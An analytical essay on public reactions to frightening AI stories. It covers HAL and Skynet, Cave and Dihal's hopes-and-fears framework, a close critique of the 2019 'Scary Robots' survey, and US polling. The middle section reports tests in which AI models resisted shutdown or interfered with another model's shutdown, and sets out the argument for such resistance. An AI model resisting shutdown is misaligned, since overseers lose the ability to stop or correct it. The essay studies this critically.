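# Public responses to frightening stories about AI, and what they mean for communicating risk and ethics

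## Threat stories about AI and how responses to them are measured

A threat narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) is a story, factual or fictional, in which AI harms, replaces or overpowers people. Novelists and film-makers have told such stories for generations. Journalists retell them about new products, and some of the researchers who build AI now give similar warnings. Social scientists study how the public responds, partly because public opinion affects which systems people will accept and which laws governments pass. Scholars disagree about what communicators should do. Some hold that frightening stories misrepresent the technology or distract from the harm it already does. Others think the danger is real and that playing it down would be dishonest. Judging between these views takes some history, a few definitions and an understanding of what can be learned from surveys.

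### From Frankenstein to Skynet

Stories about artificial servants and soldiers are much older than computers. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) starts with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens to help him at his forge, and with Talos, a bronze giant who throws boulders at invaders off Crete. These figures mostly represented hopes for a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires. Medieval rumours were darker. People said the scholar Roger Bacon had a bronze head that could answer any question, and such tales usually end with somebody destroying the head.

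The modern pattern comes from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), although its creature is flesh, not machinery. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which grew out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, treats the novel as the model for every later story of human creations rising up. It notes that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called this theme the "Frankenstein complex". Shelley's plot is also about the creator's neglect, which is what makes it frightening. Victor Frankenstein makes a living being, recoils from it and walks away, and it turns violent after everyone it approaches has rejected it.

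Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are factory-made workers who rebel against their makers and destroy them. The play's first audiences had recently experienced production lines, mechanised war and revolution, all of which appear in it. Cave and Dihal consider rebellion the most potent fear about AI, and the one writers have returned to most persistently as the technology changed.

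In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the rebel is a single computer, HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship. After HAL appears to make an error, two astronauts plan to disconnect it, and HAL kills all of the crew but one. It shows no hatred and kills them because they have become an obstacle to its mission. In *The Terminator* (1984), the threat is Skynet, a military defence network that becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors. Editors still illustrate news about AI with the film's metal skeleton, and some campaigners want them to stop.

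The four stories are about different threats, which the label "robot uprising" can obscure. A ban on letting machines command nuclear weapons, for example, would stop Skynet but have no effect on HAL.

### The hopes-and-fears framework

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and grouped their findings into four pairs, each made up of a hope and the fear it contains.

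The hope for immortality comes with a fear of inhumanity. People hope that AI will cure disease and hold off ageing, perhaps indefinitely. But a body that lasts for centuries through constant repair and replacement may stop being recognisably one's own, so people also fear losing their identity and becoming more machine than human.

The hope of ease is a life free of work. The corresponding fear is obsolescence, because a machine that can do all of a person's drudgery can also take the person's job. The same event can fulfil the hope for a firm's owner and the fear for its staff.

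Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy desires, including the desire for a friend who is always there and always listens. Alienation follows if the friend is too good, because real people are busy and moody and have needs of their own, and someone used to perfect attention may come to prefer the machine.

The final hope, dominance, is that AI will give its owners power over others, mainly through better weapons. The matching fear is an uprising, since an AI strong enough to defeat every enemy is also strong enough to defeat its owners.

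Cave and Dihal argue that the hopes are unstable because fulfilling them takes machines with intellect and agency, in effect minds of their own, and these same attributes make HAL and Skynet frightening. They trace the problem to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal said that the qualities that would let a machine fulfil our hopes would also let it choose not to. On this account, the difference between the hope and the fear is whether we stay in control. Some independent support comes from an analysis presented at the Royal Society workshops, which used a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

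The argument fits dominance and uprising best. It fits alienation less well, because the machine in that story does exactly what its user wants, so nobody loses control of it. Whether it fits obsolescence depends on whose control is meant, since an employer may keep full control of a system that puts the staff out of work. The argument shows only that each hope makes its fear possible, and no survey of stories can show how probable that fear is.

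Cave and Dihal drew the framework from English-language Western works, so it describes what those writers imagined and leaves out some other concerns. For example, bank software that rejects loan applicants because of where they live fits none of the four pairs, so a questionnaire built on the pairs will miss people's worries about it.

### Stories, frames and claims

The 300 works include both novels and non-fiction, which suits a study of the imagination. But judging whether a frightening message is honest requires distinguishing between a fictional story, a news frame and a reasoned claim about risk.

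Fiction writers do not have to follow the evidence, and they usually need something to go wrong. For example, Dihal, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, calls Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the rules that his fictional robots must obey, "a storytelling device". She finds it slightly terrifying that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some aspects and so suggests how to judge it. The literature review in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors* sorts the frames that people use for AI and robots into four kinds. Progress frames present AI as a driver of social advance, and threat frames present it as dangerous. A third kind emphasizes how humanlike the machines are, and a fourth presents AI as something people have made, so that its successes and failures are human ones. Two opposed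 frames can both be accurate. Threat frames date back to the early computers, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. Oxford University Press (2018), in a post on press coverage of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, quotes a newspaper that called an early model of Turing's machine "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb". Other newspapers of the time predicted mass redundancy or human extinction.

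A reasoned claim has premises, and a critic can say which one is wrong.

HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a fictional machine that resists being switched off. For more than half a century, audiences have remembered the scene in which the last astronaut shuts it down, but the scene is not evidence about real computers.

The same content reached the news in 2025. Palisade Research, an AI safety company, gave popular AI models a set of tasks and then told them to shut themselves off. Some, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, resisted. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gave two possible explanations: the models might be developing a "survival drive", or the behaviour might result from how they prioritise tasks. Although both explanations describe the same test results, the first suggests a creature that does not want to die,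 while the second sounds like a fault engineers could fix. When other researchers reported that models would interfere with the shutdown of a fellow model, Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, wrote of kill switches and "rogue AI". By November an opinion piece, Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), was suggesting that today's models might be harder to shut down than HAL was in the film.

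The argument that an AI system might resist being switched off is roughly that a system cannot finish its task once it is off. A system that can plan, and that knows somebody may switch it off, therefore has a reason to stay on, whatever its task. The argument does not require the system to be afraid or conscious. But a system that gave more weight to obeying the off switch than to finishing its task would still stop, so the argument also needs the premise that developers cannot yet reliably give a system the priorities they intend. *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an essay in Nautilus, defends a broad version of this premise. According to the essay, any near-term attempt to build human values into a system will produce a flawed copy, because those values are too complex to write down by hand, nobody is close to inferring them in full from behaviour, and people disagree with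 one another. The flaws may do little harm in a weak system, but a more intelligent system can change the world more, and so take it further from what anyone wanted.

This argument has several possible weaknesses. Teaching an AI to obey an off switch is far simpler than teaching it all of human values, so the broad premise may not hold in the narrow case. Engineers may also solve the problem before the systems become powerful enough for it to matter. Palisade's tests show that current training does not guarantee compliance, but they leave open why the models resisted and are far from showing that resistance would end in catastrophe.

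Stories about AI and claims about it borrow from each other. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In the passage that the philosopher Luciano Floridi quotes in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Good found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction. *Culture in the Code* (2026) suggests that people who expect AI to bring extinction and people who expect it to bring flourishing have both taken from old myths the premise that human-level AI is inevitable. That may well be right as history, but a premise or warning can be true even if it first appeared in a myth or a film.

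Most of the disputed claims concern either existential risk or present harms. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or audio), lost jobs and harm to children. Researchers on narrative draw similar distinctions. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, whose accounts of the negative stories fell into the "existentially spectacular", in which AI surpasses humans and takes over, and the "individually threatening", in which it endangers a person's livelihood or safety. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (Tucker, 2025) distinguishes "strong" narratives, about superhuman machines and transformative power, from "weak" ones, about particular uses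 in particular places. In eight World Health Organization documents on future technologies, Tucker found strong narratives only rarely, and only in introductions, where they served to justify the urgency of the exercise. The rest dealt with matters such as data quality and bias, so someone who read only the introduction could be misled about what the document covers.

### What surveys can measure

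"Are people afraid of AI?" combines several questions. Concern is how worried people say they are. Perceived likelihood is how probable they think the feared outcome is. Salience is how high they rank the issue among everything they care about. Willingness to act is whether they would do anything about it, such as sign a petition, change their vote or give money.

Sensible people can believe a prediction about AI without worrying about it, and can worry about AI without considering it the most important problem or acting on their concern. A nurse might put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5% and be very concerned, which is reasonable because the loss would be total. She might still name hospital waiting times as the most important problem facing the country, and have no intention of writing to a politician about AI because she doubts that it would help. Her retired neighbour might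 be certain that AI will take over most office work, but not be worried because he no longer works. A poll that asked only about concern could wrongly suggest that she campaigns about AI and that he doubts what it can do.

Survey data show the same gap between concern and perceived likelihood. In a British survey built on the hopes-and-fears framework, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (*Scary Robots*, 2019) asked about the two separately. 51% of respondents were concerned about alienation, the prospect of people preferring AI to human company, and 18% thought it likely. Even if everyone who thought it likely was also concerned, 33% of respondents were worried about something they did not rate as likely.

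Salience is the easiest of the four to mismeasure. A pollster who asks "How concerned are you about AI?" has already put AI in the respondent's mind, and many people will politely report some concern about whatever they are asked about. When an open question asks for the country's most important problems, respondents have to think of AI themselves and weigh it against problems such as rent and food prices. People can therefore report high concern when prompted even if they hardly ever think about AI. Willingness to act is also hard to measure, because saying one would sign a petition takes no effort. Some researchers offer a real petition, or a real chance to donate, and count who takes it up.

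An ordinary poll has trouble establishing causes, however good its questions. Suppose a pollster finds that people who have watched *The Terminator* worry more about AI. The film may have worried them, people already uneasy about machines may seek out such films, or both viewing and worry may vary with age or sex. The pollster can adjust for age and sex, but not for every difference that might matter.

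A survey experiment avoids this problem by showing different material to randomly chosen groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, even in ways nobody measured, so differences in their answers can be traced to the material. The estimated effect is the average answer in one group minus the average in the other.

Palisade's shutdown results would make a good test. One group could read a report that attributes the results to a survival drive, another could read a report that attributes the same results to task priorities, and a third could read about something unrelated. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the framing, because the facts are identical. Comparing either of them with the third shows the effect of the whole report. Sample size also matters. With 1,000 people in each group and about half of them worried, the margin of error on a difference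 between two groups is roughly 4.4 percentage points at the 95% level, so a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Even with random assignment, the setting of an experiment is artificial. Participants usually answer minutes after reading something they might never have chosen, and a shift in their answers may be gone within a week. Another problem, peculiar to this subject, is that the comparison group has grown up with HAL and Skynet too. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of one more frightening story on people who have already heard a great many. That effect could be close to zero even if a lifetime of such stories has shaped what they think.

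## The British survey behind the phrase "scary robots"

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* drew its eight stories from published works, which could not show how the public felt about them. Cave and Dihal therefore surveyed people in the UK with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. One respondent described AI as "scary robots", and Cave and colleagues used the phrase in the title of their 2019 paper. The sample was modest and some of the items were badly worded. But the researchers let people describe AI in their own words before showing them any story about it, and they asked separately whether people recognised each story, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was.

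### The sample and the questions

GfK, a market research agency, ran an online panel for the BBC with more than 20,000 members, chosen to resemble the UK population. All of them were invited to take the survey, and 1,078 (about 5%) completed it. The researchers then weighted the answers so that members of under-represented groups counted for more. Weighting can correct for having too few young men, but not for having too many people who like answering questions about technology. Respondents owned phones and laptops at about the usual British rates, which is somewhat reassuring. Only 1% chose "technology scares me" as the statement that fitted them best. The 2024 survey in NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* used a panel whose members are randomly selected, which is a sounder starting point.

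All respondents answered the questions in the same order. They first answered two questions about devices and the role of technology in their lives, then said whether they had heard of AI. Of the respondents, 85% had, 11% had not and 4% did not know. The survey ended there for anyone who did not answer yes. The rest explained how they would describe AI to a friend before seeing a definition of it as computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating.

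Next came the eight stories, in random order and without any label marking them as hopes or fears. Each was a single sentence beginning "AI might", and they continued as follows:

- **Immortality:** "revolutionise medicine, treatment and drugs so that we could live forever".
- **Inhumanity:** "enhance our bodies so much that we become more machine than human".
- **Ease:** "make our day-to-day lives easier", the reason being that "we could ask computers to do more tasks for us".
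- **Obsolescence:** "mean we become over reliant on machines" and also "replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising".
- **Gratification:** "become the perfect friend, there to listen whenever we need", and one "ready to meet our every desire".
- **Alienation:** "cater to all our desires so well" that people would "prefer AI interaction to human interaction".
- **Dominance:** "help strengthen our military power because it could provide smarter weapons".
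- **Uprising:** "enable computers to become more powerful than us".

Respondents said which of these they had come across in the media or in conversation, and how concerned or excited each one made them. They also said how likely they thought each one was and whether they expected it to affect them in their lifetime. Finally, they said whether they felt able to influence how AI develops.

This order kept the researchers' stories from influencing the open descriptions, which people gave before reading any of them. The stories could still have influenced the later answers, because by the time people rated their concern they had seen all eight, including four fears. Shuffling the order of the stories does not remove that exposure.

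### How people described AI

Of the roughly 916 people who reached the open question, 622 answered it. The researchers judged 42% of the descriptions of AI plausible, meaning that they mentioned computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions. A quarter (156 people) mentioned robots. About 12% included a hope or a fear, such as "Computers doing things instead of people. I hate it".

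The 42% comes to about 261 people, or 24% of the full sample, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of respondents. Some of those who skipped the question could no doubt have answered it, so the share of British people who had a reasonable idea of AI in 2019 remains unknown. The abstract also describes the people who mentioned robots as people who "thought it meant robots". But someone can mention robots and still understand AI fairly well, for example by writing that AI is what lets a robot think.

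Cave and colleagues consider the robot answers less accurate because many robots are not intelligent and AI does not need a body. They worry that the confusion encourages people to think about armed robots rather than biased algorithms. They may be right, but they did not ask about bias, so their data cannot confirm this.

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,790 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Tools and brains each made up 10% and robots 8%, with robots becoming more common over that period. The 8% does not show a fall from the British survey's 25%, because the American study was done in a different country and collected metaphors rather than descriptions.

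In the British survey, 7.7% of the descriptions expressed anxiety. These came from about 48 people, 36 of whom wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Cave and colleagues take these short replies as a sign that a significant minority see AI as inevitably or inherently bad. One word is weak evidence for that, since many people find surgery scary and still think it does good. The replies do show that fear was the first thing that came to mind for some people, before any researcher had mentioned a threat.

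### Reactions to the eight stories

The scale for feelings ran from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited, and divided the likelihood scale the same way. The table lists the stories from best known to least known.

| Story | Recognised it | Concerned | Excited | Average score (1–10) | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
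| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 3 | 35% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 7 | 48% | 5% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 3 | 30% | 16% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 5 | 42% | 7% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 4 | 18% | 25% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 7 | 19% | 28% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 6 | 18% | 26% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 4 | 12% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality drew more excitement than concern. The gap for immortality was four points, about the margin of error for that difference, so it could be due to chance.

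Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought four of the stories likely: ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising. But by their own cut-off, none of the four reached a majority, and the highest figure was 48%. More people gave each of these stories a score of 8 to 10 than a score of 1 to 3, though for uprising more than half gave a score in neither range. A majority of each age group, between 52% and 58%, did expect ease to affect them personally in their lifetime, compared with between 20% and 23% for uprising.

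The researchers also say that they report results with a p-value of 0.05 "or higher", presumably meaning lower, and they wrongly explain such a value as 95% confidence that a claim is valid. The American Statistical Association states, in principles that appear in the Association for Psychological Science's *Statistics Organization Speaks Out on P-Values*, that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true. The percentages in the table do not depend on this, but the paper's claims about differences between men and women, or between age groups, deserve some caution.

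### The drawback inside the hope

The paper's main inference is that people can see the drawback in a hopeful story. The best evidence is the response to the "perfect friend", described as a companion who always listens. The description mentions no harm, but 30% of respondents were concerned and 11% excited. Cave and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that respondents had looked past the cheerful wording and seen that machines would be replacing people. Some of the open answers support this conclusion because they express anxiety about such replacement.

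Nobody asked those 30% what troubled them. They must have brought the worry to the sentence themselves, but it need not have been alienation. A friend who is always listening might have made some people think of surveillance, and others may simply have found the idea of a machine that meets "our every desire" distasteful.

Dominance, the other hopeful story with more concern than excitement, is weaker evidence. As the researchers say, powerful new weapons can worry people regardless of who owns them, and a pacifist could dislike the item without thinking of a machine uprising. People outside Britain are also uneasy about such weapons. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode et al. (2024) found that views leaned negative in a survey of four countries, including India and Japan.

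Cave and colleagues go further and suggest that a significant number of people respond to the underlying scenario according to their predispositions, "regardless of how it is framed". Their figures make this hard to accept as a general claim. Ease and obsolescence both describe machines taking over what people do, yet concern was 13% for ease and 51% for obsolescence. In the other three pairs, concern was 11 to 21 percentage points higher for the fear than for the hope. The paired sentences differ in content as well as tone, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of framing. Still, the gaps should have been much smaller if people had mostly been reacting to a shared scenario.

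The researchers also point out that concern was higher than excitement on average. Across all eight stories, concern averaged about 35% and excitement about 14%, but half of the stories are fears, which would be expected to cause concern. Among the four hopes alone, concern averaged 24.5% and excitement 20.5%. The researchers end the paper by saying that in some parts of the world a majority see downsides in supposedly utopian portrayals, but in this survey concern about a hopeful story never rose above 34%.

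Because the same people rated all eight items, the researchers could have run a better check by counting how many of those who worried about the perfect friend also worried about alienation. Instead, they compared totals. For instance, they treat the similarity between the 20% who recognised alienation and the 16% who recognised gratification as support for the pairing, although two ideas can be equally well known without anyone connecting them.

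The rating scale also suited this theory poorly. If hopes contain fears, many people should feel concerned and excited at once, but they can't report both on a single scale from concerned to excited. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* makes this criticism of attitude surveys about robots, where a middle score can come from someone who does not care or from someone with strong feelings in both directions. On ease, immortality and gratification, between 54% and 59% of the British respondents fell outside both the concerned and the excited groups. Some of them may have felt both, which separate questions about concern and excitement would have shown.

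### Averages that do not match the percentages

The column of average scores is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. For immortality, 25% gave a score of 8 to 10 and 21% gave a score of 1 to 3. If everyone answered, the other 54% chose something from 4 to 7. The average is highest when everybody picks the top score in their band:

(0.25 × 10) + (0.54 × 7) + (0.21 × 3) = 6.91

The published average of 7 might have been rounded up from a figure as low as 6.5, but even that would require people's scores to cluster towards the top of their bands. If, more realistically, the excited group averaged 9 and the concerned group averaged 2, the people in the middle would need to average about 7.1 to bring the overall figure up to 6.5, and their scores stop at 7. Leaving out people who gave no score doesn't explain the discrepancy, because it slightly lowers the highest possible average.

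Uprising has the opposite problem. On the same assumptions, its average could round to 3 only if nearly everyone in the middle group chose 4, the lowest score open to them. The column cannot consist of medians either. The published figure for alienation is 4, but 51% of respondents gave it a score of 3 or less, so its median is at most 3. Cave and colleagues do not explain these discrepancies, and the percentages seem safer to rely on.

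The perfect friend item has a published average of 6, above the midpoint of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. If that average is right, respondents as a whole leaned slightly towards excitement about it, even though it supplies the best evidence of hidden concern. More people felt strongly negative than strongly positive, but those in between may have been mildly in favour.

A near-replication in Italy gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. For *Minding the gap(s)*, Sartori and Bocca (2022) sent a questionnaire with reworded versions of the eight stories to everyone at the University of Bologna. They reported each of the 5,391 people who completed it, most of them students, as either concerned or excited, with no middle group. On AI as a friend, 55% of women and 52% of men were concerned, a nearly even split. Excitement about immortality had exceeded concern in Britain, but in Bologna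 77% of women and 64% of men were concerned. These respondents differ from the British public, and Sartori and Bocca warn that they don't represent Italians either. Still, when more than half of respondents choose the middle of a scale, how researchers treat them can determine whether a story appears to frighten people or please them.

### What the items left unclear

The item labelled "uprising" describes only computers that become "more powerful than us", with no mention of rebellion, harm or loss of control. Someone who took this to mean calculating speed could reasonably have rated it a certainty. The 30% who thought it likely therefore cannot be counted as expecting anything like *The Terminator*, and the 45% who were concerned may have had quite different things in mind. In the Bologna version, computers become autonomous enough that "they no longer need human control", which is closer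 to an uprising. In that survey, 90% of women and 81% of men were concerned, while 29% of women and 18% of men thought it likely within 15 years.

The obsolescence item combines too many concerns. The researchers meant it to cover work and alienation to cover personal relationships, but the obsolescence sentence mentions jobs, relationships and socialising together, which they call an oversight. It also begins with overreliance on machines, a separate concern. The two stories drew identical shares of concern (51%) and excitement (8%). People still distinguished between them, since far more recognised obsolescence and thought it likely. But these figures do not show how much of the 51% was about losing work.

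*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) asked 330 Americans to name their own fears about AI. It counted 144 mentions of fewer jobs, 55 of misinformation, 26 of bias, 17 of lost privacy and 11 of weaker social ties. None of the eight items in the British survey refers to misinformation, bias or privacy. By May 2026, seven in ten people in Britain were worried about the economic effects of AI, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

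The immortality item has a milder version of the same fault. A respondent who was delighted by better drugs but thought it absurd that anyone could live forever would have had to express both opinions in one score.

### Whether the fears came from fiction

Fourteen of the 622 descriptions mentioned fiction. The works people named were all films or television series: *AI: Artificial Intelligence* six times, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* twice each, and *I, Robot* and *Star Wars* once each. Cave and colleagues rightly say that these mentions are too few to support a conclusion.

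The number also doesn't prove that films hardly matter, because people explaining a technology to a friend seldom say where they got the idea. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest at length and asked them to imagine good and bad futures with AI. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without prompting, and most of them thought the films exaggerated real problems. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The task invites stories, which probably explains much of the contrast with the British figure.

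The questions about recognition covered anything people had come across "in the media or in conversation", which could mean a novel, a news report or a chat at work, so the answers do not show where people met each idea. More men than women recognised uprising (48% against 39%) and dominance (37% against 23%), which the researchers suggest is because science fiction writers long aimed their work at adolescent boys. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not ask what anyone had read or watched. Tabloid newspapers often illustrate news about AI with the robot from *The Terminator*, so the researchers were surprised to find that people with lower incomes and less education recognised uprising less often than others did.

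Some respondents worried about stories they did not recognise, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that stories cause the fear. The survey found that 51% of respondents were concerned about alienation and 20% recognised it. Even if everyone who recognised it was also concerned, at least 31% worried about a story they could not remember hearing. The same subtraction gives at least 25% for inhumanity. Reading a single sentence in the questionnaire was apparently enough to worry these respondents. Stories may still contribute to the fear, though, because people forget where they met an idea, and a lifetime of films might prepare someone to find a new story about machines alarming.

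These figures cannot show the effect of fiction. The researchers questioned each person once, so they could not see anyone's views change after a film, and they had no comparison group that had seen less science fiction. Measuring that effect would have required a survey experiment.

Cave and colleagues recommend interviews to find out which narratives gave people their ideas about AI. Such interviews would be useful, but people cannot reliably report what has influenced them. Eight of the Budapest students told Vicsek and Pinter that science fiction had not affected them, though seven of the eight had already mentioned it unprompted.

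### Why people felt unable to influence AI

61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. This figure alone doesn't show whether AI made people feel unusually powerless, because hardly anyone can influence a large technical industry and there was no matching question about, say, cars or medicines. The reasons respondents gave are more informative.

Some respondents thought they were too old to have a say in AI. "Who is going to listen to an 80 year old?" one asked, and a 58-year-old wrote that AI "is being developed for the under-50s". Others, of all ages, thought nothing could stop the technology. As one put it, "that shit's out of the bottle now". About 30% said nobody wanted their opinion ("Who is going to ask me?"), and a similar share said they lacked the expertise.

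Many respondents named who they thought was in charge, usually critically. "Companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks", wrote one. Another expected the decisions to come from "Government not man in street", while another wrote, "Our governments are too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". A few replies were more hopeful. One respondent thought consumers could have some influence together by choosing carefully which AI products to buy.

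Only some of these answers express fatalism, the belief that AI will develop in the same way whatever people do. The answer that it is "out of the bottle" is fatalistic, but the complaint that "politicians and business never listen" is not, because it makes sense only if politicians and businesses could act differently. A reader who sees only the combined figure of 61.8% would miss that many of these people thought AI could be steered and resented having no part in it.

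People's feeling of powerlessness was unrelated to which of the eight stories they recognised. If frightening stories made people feel helpless, we might expect those who knew the stories about uprising or obsolescence to feel more powerless. The test is weak, because recognising a story is a poor measure of how much of it someone has absorbed, but it is the only one in the paper that checks whether exposure is related to an outcome.

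Cave and colleagues nevertheless hope that different stories could help. They recommend research into whether less extreme narratives, accounts of real applications, or stories that give the audience an active part in developing AI would make the technology seem less overwhelming. They also want studies of how the news portrays technology companies and non-experts, how much control people feel they have over AI in their own lives, and attitudes in other cultures. But their respondents' answers suggest a limit to what new stories could achieve. Someone who asks "Who is going to ask me?" objects to how companies and governments make decisions, and would have good reason to keep objecting until one of them sought that person's views.

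## What people say about the dangers of AI now

Cave and colleagues published their survey in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. About half of American adults now use a chatbot, and pollsters asked about AI throughout 2026. Roughly half of Americans feel more concerned than excited about AI, and nearly two-thirds think it is developing too fast. People in most other countries are more positive about it. It is much harder to say how many people expect AI to do something terrible, because the figure depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

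### Concern in the United States since 2021

The most useful record of American opinion comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation that has asked its panel the same question since 2021. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the latest round, 3,488 adults answered between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The table uses the yearly results in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

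| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the total has hardly changed after that. But concern has risen by 13 points since 2023 among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Figures for a single age group are less precise than the total, though changes this large are unlikely to be chance.

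The question measures which feeling is stronger, not how strong either one is. Someone who finds automated customer service mildly annoying, and sees nothing to look forward to, gives the same answer as someone who expects AI to kill everyone. The 52% is therefore a fair measure of the public mood but a poor estimate of how many people are frightened.

The share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI also rose, from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023 and 48% in February 2026, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). If simply hearing more about AI made people more worried, concern should have kept rising after 2023. This is a weak test of the effect of frightening stories, because people also hear about AI from advertisements and from colleagues who like it.

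By the autumn of 2026, executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and company insiders were saying publicly that the technology could end all life on Earth. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development without stopping it, and they were optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

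A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, followed three weeks later. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew Research Center (2026) had asked 5,119 adults almost the same question in February, before that autumn's warnings, and 63% said "too quickly". The two polls are not perfectly comparable, but they give no sign that the warnings produced a surge in this view.

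The two polls differ in the rest of their answers. The February survey offered "not sure" as an option, and 16% chose it. Only 19% said the pace was about right, and 2% said it was too slow. So people who think AI is moving too fast seem to say so whether or not they can answer "not sure", while a good part of the contentment in the October poll may come from people with no firm view.

### Why the wording matters so much

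Polls about human extinction need particular care because small changes to the question can change the result a lot, even when nobody's opinion has changed. For example, five people might put the chance of AI ever causing extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. If a pollster asks whether it is possible, four of them (80%) should say yes. If the pollster asks whether it is likely, only the last person (20%) should say yes. Even that person may say no if the question adds "within the next ten years", since they may expect most of the danger to come later. If the pollster instead asks how concerned they are, and counts "somewhat concerned" together with "very concerned", the people at 5%, 20% and 60% could all reasonably be included, which makes the result 60%.

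All of these figures describe the same five people, and a newspaper could report any of them as the share who fear that AI will destroy humanity. The CBS News finding doesn't show how many Americans expect extinction, because it measures how worried people are rather than how likely they think harm is, and because harm to "people" could mean anything from one injury to the loss of the whole species.

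Two survey questions from early 2026 show the effect of the answer scale. Both asked how AI would affect the respondent's own life. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's day-to-day lives. In its February survey, Pew Research Center asked whether AI's impact on "you, personally" over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, and allowed people to answer both or neither.

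| | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Pew, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or negative | 55% | 31% |
| Good or positive | 34% | 23% |
| Equally both | Not offered | 27% |
| Unsure or no answer | About 11% | About 20% |
| Negative share of those who took a side | 62% | 57% |

Most of the difference between the two polls in the first row disappears among people who took a side. Of those people, about 62% were negative in the first poll and 57% in the second. The first row alone could lead a reader to think that one of the pollsters had made a mistake, or that fear had nearly doubled in a month. The polls show a majority expecting harm only when people have no way to say that they expect both harm and benefit.

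People are more pessimistic when asked about AI in general than when asked about its effect on their own lives. In the same February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one.

Survey results also depend on which emotion words people can choose. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 26% of Americans said they felt "concerned" about AI's growing role in everyday life over the next decade. That is half the share in the Pew trend, which covers much the same subject. YouGov's respondents could also choose "cautious", which was more popular than "concerned" across the 17 markets (22% against 17%). Some people who count as concerned when the alternative is "excited" would probably call themselves cautious if they could.

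### What people say they are afraid of

Many people now picture something different when they hear the word "AI". In their February survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001*, made up 8% of answers, and another 4% were simply negative. Robots were about as rare among the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues gathered, and people's descriptions of AI became warmer and more humanlike during that study. The share of people who were concerned stayed at about half throughout, so concern does not seem to depend on picturing a robot.

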